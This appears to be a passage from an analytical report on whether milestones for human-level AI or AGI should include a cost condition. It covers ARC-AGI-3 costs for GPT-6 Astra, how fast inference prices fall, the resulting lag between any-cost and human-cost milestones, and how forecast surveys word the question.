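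Astra does much worse on price. Its best run cost $342 a game, about 27 times the $12.78 that ARC Prize paid a person per attempt, before bonuses. This somewhat overstates the gap, because Astra solved almost every game it attempted and people fail more often. If people solve 42% of games, as they did in the public set, and get a $5 bonus for each success, a *solved* game costs about $12.78 / 0.42 + $5, or $35, which is about a tenth of Astra's cost. Some participants received up to $140 a session instead of $115, which would raise the human figure to about $42, still far below Astra's.

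Astra costs about 500,000 times as much as a person when compared with ARC Prize's other human figure, the 0.067 cents' worth of energy that a player's brain uses per game. The comparison is uneven because Astra's retail price has to cover chips, buildings, staff and any profit as well as electricity, whereas the figure for the brain covers only electricity, and nobody could hire a person for that amount.

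A fair comparison would set the price of the service against a person's pay, or the model's energy use against the brain's. OpenAI doesn't publish how much energy Astra used, but if electricity made up 5% of the price, it would cost about $17 a game, still roughly 25,000 times the cost of the brain's energy. The brain is cheaper either way. A cost condition should use pay, because a buyer chooses between paying for the model and paying for a person.

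Later models have probably narrowed the cost gap with humans. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists its prices as 20% below GPT-6 Astra's for new input and output, and 60% below for cached input. If it used as many tokens as the 99.9% run, each game would cost between $137 and $274, still at least four times the human price for a solved game.

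A purpose-built system can already be much cheaper. One entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scored 85.1% on the 25 public games for $332, or about $13 a game. That is close to a person's cost per attempt and well below a person's cost per solution. However, the developers reported the result themselves, and anyone can study the public games in advance. ARC Prize warns against treating such scores as progress towards AGI. In its own tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model's score on another game stayed at 0%. This suggests that the harness's developers had supplied some of the understanding that the test was supposed to measure.

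### The record runs and the $10,000 limit

All twelve Astra runs cost more than ARC Prize's own limit of $10,000 per run. The leaderboard still carries a note that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and the testing policy, which ARC Prize has updated since the Astra results, still rules out any run above that amount. When ARC Prize announced the scores, it called them state of the art and referred readers to the leaderboard for the rest, but it didn't explain the exception.

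ARC Prize had already published a run that was far over budget, the high setting of the o3 preview in 2024, but left it out of the ranking. In June 2026 it noticed that Opus 4.8 had gone over $10,000 on the 55 Semi-Private games, and promised to set a firm maximum cost for each game from then on. Dividing $10,000 equally among the 55 games gives $182 a game. Astra's cheapest run averaged $315 a game, so a $182 maximum would have cut off many of its games.

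ARC Prize seems to treat the limit as a rule for ordinary tests and to set it aside when a result is remarkable enough. That is sensible if the purpose is to find out what machines can do. If it had enforced the limit, nobody would have learned from these runs that a model could learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. But a limit with such exceptions can't also serve as the efficiency requirement in a definition of AGI. It was never well suited to that anyway, because at $182 a game it allows 14 times what a person cost per attempt.

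ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, for reasons unrelated to cost. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is complex and open-ended. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Its next tests may cover open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself.

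Chollet had reasoned in much the same way about the o3 preview. He noted that $27 a task wasn't yet economical when a person cost $5, but he expected the price to fall quickly. He said the model was not an AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

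## Arguments for and against putting cost in the milestone

Whether a milestone for human-level AI should include cost depends on what people need the milestone for. Similarly, ARC Prize could set its spending limit aside to find out what GPT-6 Astra could do, but not to help one team win its competition. Aguilera Briones distinguishes several uses for a definition of AGI. Forecasters need a definition tied to trends they can measure. People who want protective measures to start early can tolerate some false alarms, but a regulator who has to rule on whether AGI has arrived can't.

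Even if efficiency is part of intelligence, the usual reason for setting the limit at a human wage is economic.

### Marking when the economy changes

1. *A milestone should mark the point at which large consequences begin.*

People might prefer a warning before the consequences begin, and an any-cost milestone could provide one by marking the start of the expensive early period that Forethought described. But a warning is much more useful if people know roughly how far ahead it comes. Human-level AI at any cost might arrive ten years before AI that is as cheap as a human, or on the same day. A government that waited for the any-cost milestone to begin retraining workers could therefore start ten years early, or it could already be late.

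2. *The largest consequences are the replacement of workers and much faster economic growth.*

Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, modelled how large the economic effects of AGI could be in the long run. In the model, AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. As computing power expands, it becomes the source of growth, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. This definition of AGI has no cost condition, yet these changes follow from the expansion of computing power rather than from the work becoming feasible. However, discoveries, misuse and loss of human control could matter as much as these economic changes, and a milestone based on wages may miss them.

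3. *Both of these require AI that costs no more than human work.*

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 414 tasks in American businesses that a computer vision system might take over, such as inspecting products for damage. They assumed the system would be as accurate as the worker, so the comparison came down to cost. About 36% of jobs included at least one of these tasks, but only 8% included one that was cost-effective for the employer to automate. Measured by pay, 23% of the work in these tasks was worth automating, and employers would have left the other 77% to people because the machines cost too much.

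For example, a small bakery has five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. That checking costs the bakery about $14,000 a year. By the study's estimates, a vision system to do it would cost about $1.8 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain.

These figures support the premise, but they also show that running costs only partly determine whether a system is worth buying. The computing power for the bakery's system cost about 34 cents an hour, far less than any baker earns. The system would have met a cost condition that counted only running costs, even though the bakery had no reason to buy it. Today's general-purpose models need much less engineering for each new task, so the 23% is out of date for them. But even when Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share rose no higher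 than 49%.

Checking an AI's work is another cost that cheap computing doesn't remove. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a paper that models the arrival of AGI as a race between the exponentially falling cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human attention.

The cost of running an AI can also determine whether it affects people's pay at all. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of six coders and six writers, who each score 9 at their own skill and 1 at the other. Each person earns 4.13 in a mixed team. In the same units, running one copy of an AI costs 1, and a person who stays out of this work earns 0.25.

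Suppose the AI scores 3 at both skills and coordinates slightly better than people do. It is more productive than any person working alone, because a person's weak skill holds back the whole job, but about a third less productive than a person in a mixed team. The paper's equations imply that firms would still run enough copies to lower the product's price, and people's pay would fall with it to about 1.5. Nobody would lose their job, because 1.5 is still well above 0.25. If each copy cost 3 instead of 1, no firm would run any, and pay would stay at 4.13.

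An AI copy that costs 3 is cheaper than a person who earns 4.13 and more capable than that person working alone, but it isn't worth buying. A cost condition that compares machines with individual people would still count it as meeting the milestone. Imas and colleagues present their results as scenarios, not forecasts, but the point about teams seems likely to hold outside the model, since most people work in organisations that make up for their weaknesses.

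Matching the cost of human labor may matter less for faster growth than for replacing workers. A company that can't find enough good researchers may pay several times a researcher's salary for an AI that does the same work, if the research is valuable enough. The AI Futures Project's definition of an Automated Coder allows for this.

4. *So a milestone without a cost condition comes too early.*

This argument holds for the labour market and a machine that costs $100,000 an hour. But a milestone that includes cost can be reached too late. Svanberg and colleagues found that automation became worthwhile at different prices for different tasks, not suddenly at a single price. Some tasks weren't worth automating even with a $1,000 system, while others would have justified spending more than $100 million. Between these extremes, costs had to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating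 to rise steadily.

The effects also begin before a machine can take over whole tasks. Li and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the earlier study, found that partial automation accounted for most of the savings available to individual firms. AI Impacts' version of HLMI is reached only when machines are better and cheaper at *every* task, at the very end of this process. The economic argument better supports marking the date when machines can cheaply do a large share of paid work, such as half, than the date when they can cheaply do all of it.

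### When a few runs are enough

Other consequences have little to do with wages, and they are the basis of the main argument against a cost condition.

1. *Some large consequences need only a few runs of a system.*

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution breaks down, in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. TechSpot (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents. According to a statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

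The computing cost millions of dollars, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), a news summary that attributes the estimate to OpenAI. If the bill was $5 million and all the agents ran throughout, each agent cost less than $6 an hour. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent almost a year on related problems. At $150 an hour, a year's work by two people costs about $600,000, far less than $5 million, though this leaves out the AI models that they used heavily. It may also be unfair to treat the two efforts as separate, because Buckmaster says that OpenAI began only after information about their work had reached it. OpenAI says that it was inspired by rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved.

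So the run might well fail a cost condition, but this hardly affects its importance. Physicists and mathematicians could use the theorem in the same ways if the proof had cost a hundred times as much. Cost matters more for work like a clerk's, because an office has to pay for it every day, while a discovery needs to be made only once.

One could object that the proof went beyond anything people had managed, whereas human-level AI is a lower standard. A machine that only matches people and costs more may not let anyone do anything they couldn't do more cheaply by hiring people. A criminal who can pay a skilled hacker $150 an hour has little reason to pay $100,000 for an equally skilled machine.

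An AI that costs more than human experts could still be dangerous. A human hacker can refuse a job or go to the police, and nobody can hire 10,000 experts for only a few days. AI Impacts linked loss of control to capability at any cost, and that risk doesn't depend on anyone preferring the machine to a person. A single expensive system might be enough to cause it.

2. *Somebody may pay far more than a human wage for those runs.*

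Running a $100,000-an-hour machine for a week costs $16.8 million, which many governments and large companies could afford but most criminals could not. A high cost would also restrain a machine that had escaped human control, because it would have to take over a great deal of computing power without the owners noticing.

Cost therefore matters to these dangers, but its comparison with wages doesn't, because the risk depends on how much a dangerous user can spend or how much computing power a machine can steal. A rule against misuse could set its limit in dollars and apply, for instance, to any system that can carry out a serious cyberattack for less than $1 million.

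3. *So a milestone with a cost condition can come too late.*

If running costs fall at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a machine that starts at $100,000 an hour will take three to five years to reach $50. A law that took effect only when the machine cost as little as a human worker would not apply during those years, though the gap could turn out to be much shorter.

A milestone that ignores cost could also be reached too late for these purposes. OpenAI's system found its proof without matching people at everything, and a system that was superb at breaking into computers could do great harm while failing at most ordinary jobs. For a specific danger, it is better to set a threshold for the specific ability. Aguilera Briones mentions two policies that already use capability thresholds to decide when to restrict a model, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and OpenAI's preparedness framework.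 The argument from a few runs is a good reason to leave wages out of safety rules, but a weaker reason to base those rules on human-level AI.

### Wages and chip prices in a definition

Another objection is that a cost condition puts facts about the economy into what looks like a description of a machine.

1. *Whether AI is human-level should depend only on what it can do.*

Aguilera Briones argues that economic value is not a cognitive property. A system might displace workers because it is cheap and available in large numbers, without matching them intellectually. Another might match human thinking in areas where nobody is paid. Defining general intelligence by its effect on the market therefore combines a claim about capability with the economics of deployment.

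Defenders of a cost condition can reply that human-level AI was always about replacing people with machines, as in Gubrud's 1997 definition and OpenAI's charter. Whether a machine is human-level also depends on something outside the machine, since one that matched the average adult might no longer do so if people became better educated.

The reply is fair as a historical point, but it doesn't fully justify a cost condition. Gubrud was writing about military technology, and an army might replace a soldier with a machine even if the machine cost a hundred times the soldier's pay.

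2. *A cost condition makes the answer depend on wages and chip prices as well.*

If the definition includes cost, AGI could arrive and then cease to exist without any change in what machines can do. Suppose translation is the last task that machines can't do at human cost. A machine translates as well as a professional but costs $52 an hour, while translators earn $50. If translators' pay rises to $55, the machine meets the condition and AGI has arrived. If a chip shortage then raises the machine's cost to $60, it no longer meets the condition, and AGI no longer exists.

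If chip prices rise, a machine that had reached the milestone could stop qualifying. A definition can prevent this by counting only the first date on which a machine qualifies, but a chip shortage could still delay that date. Fixing both chip prices and wages at an earlier year's levels would solve the problem, but the milestone would then no longer be tied to employers' actual choices, which was the reason for including cost.

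In Restrepo's model, wages converge in the long run to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce people's work, so the cost ratio would settle at about 1. If the definition requires machines to be cheaper than people, AI could indefinitely remain on the borderline of meeting it, even after transforming the economy.

3. *So cost does not belong in the definition.*

This goes too far for some purposes. Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition based on market effects may suit a forecast about jobs, and objects only to presenting it as a direct measure of cognition.

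A definition of AGI that includes cost mixes technical and economic facts, much as the oil industry's term "reserves" mixes physical and economic ones. Reserves are the oil that companies can extract commercially, so a rise in the oil price can increase reserves even if the amount of oil in the ground stays the same. This causes little trouble because the industry has a wider term, "resources", which includes oil that isn't yet worth extracting. The trouble with "AGI" is largely that the same term covers both what AI can do at any cost and what it can do at a commercially viable cost.

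### Naming two milestones

One compromise is to define two milestones, human-level capability at any cost and at the cost of human labor, and give each its own date. Legislators could then tie security rules to the first and help for displaced workers to the second.

*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) separates dates in a similar way. Its model has one date for when AGI could do nearly all work and another for when it does. Employers have a reason to switch faster once a machine costs no more than wages, but they still take time. This suggests that two names may be too few, because a machine can be capable and cheap for years before most employers use it. The model also assumes that only human labour creates new value, which most economists would reject, but the distinction between the dates doesn't depend on that assumption.

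Defining two milestones helps less when a law needs a single trigger. If a statute imposes certain duties once "AGI" is reached but doesn't define the term, a court would still have to decide which milestone the legislators meant. If they meant capability at any cost, a developer could avoid the trigger for a long time by not paying for an expensive enough test.

The two sides of a contract may want different milestones. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were originally due to end when AGI arrived, so OpenAI had reason to prefer whichever milestone came earlier and Microsoft whichever came later. Separate names for the two milestones might usefully have revealed this disagreement before the companies signed, but they would still have had to choose one for the contract.

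Forecasters lose the least because they can publish two dates, one with a cost limit and one without, and check them against each other. But readers then have no single number to remember and compare with older surveys. The forecast without a cost limit may also be impossible to score if nobody pays for the expensive demonstration.

### Reporting the whole curve

Evaluators could instead publish how well a system performs at each level of spending, and let readers apply their own standards. For example, they might report that a system can do 40% of a set of tasks at a tenth of what a human would cost, 70% at the same cost as a human, and 90% at a hundred times that cost. An employer would look at the 70% figure, while somebody worried about a hostile government would look at the 90%. If the system could later do 90% of the tasks at only ten times what a human would cost, readers would see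 that the cost was falling, whereas a pair of milestones would show no change until one of them was reached.

Svanberg and colleagues drew a similar curve from the employer's side, showing what share of vision work would be worth automating at each system price from $1,000 to $100 million. A government can learn much more about the effects of cheaper systems from this curve than from the single figure of 23%.

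But a curve for human-level AI would be expensive to produce. The American government's database of occupations lists 18,796 tasks, according to Li and colleagues. If the human cost of each task were $361, the average in OpenAI's GDPval test, trying every task once at a hundred times that cost would take nearly $680 million. A random sample of 500 tasks would reduce this to $18 million, but might miss the rare tasks that machines still can't do. Evaluators would also be tempted to stop before they reached the most expensive part of the curve, which matters most for the any-cost question.

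A shift in a curve can't trigger a law, so somebody has to choose a point on the curve, such as 90% of tasks at no more than a hundred times the human cost. People would then continue the dispute about cost by arguing over whether 100 is the right multiple. Developers would also know the exact threshold, and some might tune their systems to stay just short of it.

Contracts would have the same problem, and the two sides might also disagree about what a run had cost, as ARC Prize's changing estimates for the o3 preview suggest. With hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, each side would argue for the price list that suited it.

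Forecasters could work with a curve quite easily. They could predict what share of tasks machines will do at each of several prices by a given year, and score each prediction separately. But they would lose the single date of arrival, which is what most people ask them for.

Some laws and contracts could work without a trigger. An investor's share of revenue could fall slightly each time machines became able to do another 5% of tasks at human cost, and a tax that paid for retraining could rise on the same schedule. A small dispute about measurement would then have little effect on what anyone owed. A gradual scale wouldn't work for a licence, because a developer either needs one or doesn't.

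## How the cost condition moves forecast dates

A forecaster who publishes separate dates for human-level AI at any cost and at human cost has to decide how far apart to put them. This gap, the cost lag, depends on how expensive a capability is when it first appears and how quickly its price then falls.

### Calculating the cost lag

Let *R* be the cost ratio when a machine first shows the capability. Suppose that the price of the same performance then falls by a factor of *f* each year, while the human price stays the same. After *t* years the cost ratio is *R* / *f*<sup>*t*</sup>. The machine is as cheap as a person when this ratio equals 1, which happens after

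*t* = ln *R* / ln *f*

years. If *R* is 1 or less, there is no lag.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the starting cost, so even a large increase in that cost adds a fairly short delay. If prices fall tenfold a year, a machine that starts at ten times the human price matches it after one year, and one that starts at a thousand times the human price matches it after three. A chip shortage that doubled the cost of every run would add less than four months.

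The high setting of OpenAI's o3 preview cost about $4,560 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in December 2024, compared with $5 for a person, so *R* was 912. The lag would be about 6.2 years if prices fell threefold a year, 3 years if they fell tenfold, and 1.1 years if they fell 390-fold. The price did fall about 390-fold over the following year, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher at $11.64 per puzzle.

By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 could match the o3 preview's score for $0.67. If the price fell steadily between the two later tests, it fell below $5 in about February 2026, 14 months after the o3 run. This agrees with the 1.1 years, but the agreement was almost guaranteed because the 390-fold rate comes from the same price history.

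Other capabilities will probably not become cheap this fast, because newer models have probably trained on many similar puzzles and the o3 run was an unusually wasteful starting point. The lag also depends on the required score. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that in the summer of 2025 GPT-5 solved 65.7% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for $0.51 each, so if that score is enough, AI was already ten times cheaper than people.

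ARC-AGI-2 was different. In ARC Prize's 2025 comparison, *Which AI reasoning model is best*, the top model scored 8.6% at $1.93 a task. That was about a ninth of what the human panel cost, so the model was limited by ability rather than price. At the end of the year, an outside team's system scored 54% at $30 a task, still short of the panel's average of 60%. Six months later, Opus 4.8 passed that average at $1.68 a task. The cost condition therefore delayed the date of matching the average tester by at most about half a year, and possibly not at all.

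GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC-AGI-3 video games in September 2026 cost about ten times as much per solved game as a person did. If AI prices fall five- to tenfold a year, AI should match the human cost between about September 2027 and February 2028.

### How fast prices fall

The most careful estimate of *f* comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model used on three tests. They then fitted the equation

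ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *c* × *t*

where *s* is the share of questions a model gets right and *t* is the time in years. The second term allows for the fact that better scores cost more. The third shows how the price of a fixed score changes, so *f* is *e*<sup>−*c*</sup>. They left out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, because an economical buyer would have no reason to use it.

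| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A figure below 1 would mean that prices had risen, so the software data, with only 13 price points, are consistent with no fall at all. This is unfortunate because software is the closest of the three to paid work.

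Epoch AI's rough estimate is similar, with costs falling five- to tenfold a year. In one of its examples, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much, which over eight months is a rate of about fivefold a year.

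Other estimates of how fast prices are falling are much higher. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and the underlying analysis found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. But newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question, so the price per token can fall much faster than the price of an answer. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI now considers that analysis weak evidence.

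The statistical method can matter as much as the data. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fitted the price history of one set of programming exercises in three ways, which gave halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months. Compounded over a year, these mean that prices fall about 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell faster for better performance. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on the science questions, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Human-level AI would start at the top of any such range, so its price might fall quickly at first. The decline may then slow as the capability ages, because the lowest scores are also the oldest achievements. If a machine started at 912 times the human price, and its price fell 31-fold in the first year but only 1.7-fold in each later year, it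 would take more than seven years to reach the human price. If the fast rate continued, it would take two.

| Cost ratio at the start | Lag at a 1.7-fold yearly fall | 3-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold | 31-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 years | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 years | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 8.7 years | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 (a $100,000-an-hour machine and a $50-an-hour worker) | 14.3 years | 6.9 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
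| 200,000 (AI Impacts' ten-billion-dollar clerk) | 23.0 years | 11.1 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

Whether prices keep falling depends on why they are falling. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run. Competition keeps the prices of these models close to the cost of the hardware, so falling profit margins should explain little of the trend. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a factor of roughly 3 for better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. On the mathematics test, prices for all models together fell about two and a half times as fast as for open models, probably in part because competition cut into margins. That part of the decline can't continue once margins reach zero.

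Epoch AI gives two more reasons why the fall in costs might slow. Developers cut costs by training small models to imitate large ones, but below some size a model is probably too small to be a capable agent however they train it. These small models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measured fall may overstate the real one.

### Whether new capabilities are getting more expensive

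So far *R* has been fixed, but the lag will grow if each new capability first appears at a higher cost ratio than the last. Suppose the starting ratio is above 1 and triples every year, while prices fall tenfold a year. A capability that first appears a year after another then has a lag about 0.48 years (ln 3 / ln 10) longer, so the two become affordable almost a year and a half apart. A forecaster who extended the any-cost trend would be more and more wrong about employment.

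Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence that costs are rising. On their three tests, the cost of running the record-setting model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while the price of a fixed score falls, because each new record takes more computation. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

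They also compared progress with and without an adjustment for cost. On the science questions, performance at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as the unadjusted trend. The difference was much smaller on the mathematics and software tests. On the mathematics test, for example, a model limited to $0.10 did about as well as a $1.00 model had three months earlier, so a tenfold smaller budget meant a delay of about three months. This is one of the few direct measurements of how a spending limit moves a date. But a limit matching the cost of a human would be far above a dollar on that test, so it would probably have caused less delay.

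#### Ord's hourly costs

Ord examined how the cost of AI agents compares with that of people as tasks get longer. The comparison uses METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Ord's "hourly cost" is the cost of running the model on a task of that length, divided by the length in hours. If a model with a two-hour horizon costs $20 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $10, however long the model itself takes.

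METR had published a graph of the horizon each model reached at different levels of spending. The human line was nearly straight, at about $120 an hour, because paying a person to do an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rose and then flattened. Ord found the point on each curve where the hourly cost was lowest, and called it the model's sweet spot. The hourly cost at that point ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, so every model was cheaper than a person at its sweet spot.

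The models cost much more per hour near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4's hourly cost rose to $13. GPT-5's was about $13 for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord also marked a saturation point on each curve, where a 10% increase in spending lengthened the horizon by only 1%. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs both at their saturation points and at their sweet spots. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

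Even the worst of these figures implies a fairly short lag. At $350 an hour, an attempt at a 90-minute task costs $525. If half of the attempts fail, each success costs $1,050, about 5.8 times the $180 for the person. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, the lag is nine to thirteen months. Ord's more important claim is that this ratio is growing.

Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the evidence. The graph covered only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Correcting this might make the estimates several times lower, and those two models account for much of the apparent rise. Ord also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which would have been the most direct test. Epoch AI adds that every model in the analysis was at the frontier when released, so the comparison doesn't show how cheap the same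 abilities later became.

#### Longer tasks and the cost of a single run

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) gives two reasons the cost of AI work can rise. Models may be doing longer tasks, for which a person would also charge more, or they may cost more relative to a person on the same task. If a model's tasks become ten times longer and its bills ten times larger, the ratio of its cost to a person's stays the same. Only the second kind of increase brings AI closer to the human price. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay's graphs use invented data, so they don't show which kind of increase is more common.

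A more serious problem for Ord's method is that the spending on METR's graph is a limit for each task, while a model's horizon depends on its results on tasks of many lengths. Suppose a model needs a large budget to finish some four-hour tasks, and these successes raise its estimated horizon to about an hour and a half. Ord's method then divides the budget needed for a four-hour task by an hour and a half, which makes the hourly cost too high. In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 per task to give it a horizon in that range. Across the models in the data, the method overstates the median hourly cost of successful work near the horizon by a factor of 9 to 64.

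Multiplying the number of tokens in each of METR's runs by retail prices gives a more direct estimate. For successful runs on tasks close to a model's horizon, the median ratio of the model's cost to a person's shows no upward trend from one frontier model to the next. It was about 3% for the frontier models of early 2026, or $3.60 for work that would take a person an hour at $120 an hour.

In the same data, a spending limit barely changes how quickly models' horizons grow. A model's *affordable* horizon is the longest task it has at least a 50% chance of completing within the limit. Since 2024, this horizon has doubled about every three months with no limit, and every 3.0 to 3.3 months with limits of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human cost.

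A cost limit can delay forecast dates without changing the doubling time, because it can shorten every model's horizon by the same proportion. Halving the horizon delays every milestone by one doubling time, or about three months, and cutting it to a quarter delays them by about six. Even the strictest limit shortened the horizon only modestly, so on these tasks it probably delayed the dates only by months. A limit set at the full human cost would have delayed them less.

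This is better evidence than Ord's graph because it uses more and newer models and counts what each run consumed, but it has weaknesses. Models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them, which would make the 3% too low. Counting failed runs noticeably raises the figures for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive. METR's data give only the total number of tokens, so the costs depend on a guess that about half were input and half output. The software that ran the models also differed, and the strictest limits leave fewer models for estimating a trend. Finally, these costs exclude the time a person spends checking the work, which made up nearly all of the cost of using GPT-5 in OpenAI's GDPval test.

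If the 3% is roughly right, developers could spend about thirty times as much per attempt before the computing alone cost as much as a person. Any extra ability they gained by spending beyond that would bring the any-cost date forward without pushing the human-cost date back. A growing lag between the two dates can therefore be good or neutral news for people waiting for cheap AI, if it grows because somebody has demonstrated the expensive version sooner.

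### What surveys can and can't show

It would be a mistake to measure the lag by comparing the HLMI median of 2030 that the AI Futures Project reported with AI Impacts' 2047. This looks like a comparison between surveys with and without a cost condition, because the AI Futures Project didn't mention cost when it reported its median. The condition might therefore seem to account for some of the 17-year difference.

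But the forecasters with the 2030 median had a cost condition too. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the original question, which refers to machines that do every cognitive task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The AI Futures Project's later summary left out the cost condition. Epoch AI's analysis of the results quotes a version that includes it, but in that version the machines must do every task, not only cognitive ones. Both forecasts therefore include cost, though they may differ in whether they include physical work.

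The two surveys also questioned very different people. AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in autumn 2023. Binksmith and colleagues recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and a newsletter, between November 2024 and January 2025, when OpenAI announced o3. Of the 73% of these respondents who had any experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Three quarters of all 421 thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would have extremely bad results. People who follow a newsletter about rapid AI progress probably expect faster progress than the average researcher does.

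Forecast dates also change in response to news. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, the AI Impacts median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, a year before. Both surveys included cost in the definition. The 13-year change is larger than the cost lag would be for almost any starting price at the usual estimates of *f*.

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecast dates is the 69-year gap that Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found between HLMI (2047) and full automation of labour (2116), two questions with the same cost condition. Even a difference in cost could hardly have produced such a gap. If prices fell only 1.7-fold a year, a machine would have to start at about eight quadrillion times the human price for it to take 69 years to become as cheap as a human.

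The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a later survey, reports answers from April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under this definition, inference can cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour.

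The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047 under the same assumption. Without that assumption the dates would be later, and a person who held all of the median expert's views would not reach a 50% chance until the late 2050s.

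The cost allowance makes very little difference to this forecast. Cutting the limit from five times the human cost to exactly the human cost would add ln 5 / ln *f* years, where *f* is the factor by which prices fall each year. That is one year if prices fall fivefold a year, and about eight months if they fall tenfold. The experts' middle range runs from 2039 to 2065, so a difference of a year would be hard to see in the results.

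The same panel also made a forecast with no cost condition. Experts gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. This forecast is for a test of software skills, while the one with a cost condition is for nearly all office work, so the 20 years between the experts' two dates shouldn't be treated as a cost lag.

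| Forecast | Asked or published | Limit on cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Cheaper than people | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Cheaper than people | 2116 |
| HLMI, Binksmith and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | Cheaper than people | 2030 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute experts | April to May 2026 | Five times the human cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
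| Eight-hour software tasks, same experts | April to May 2026 | None | 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Depends on the value of the research | Likely 2027 |
| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | None | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

A survey could easily measure the effect of the cost condition by leaving the words "and more cheaply" out of the question for a random half of its respondents. None of these surveys reports such an experiment. The experiment might show only a small difference even if the true lag were long, because some respondents may overlook the words.

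### Forecasting models and the November 2026 update

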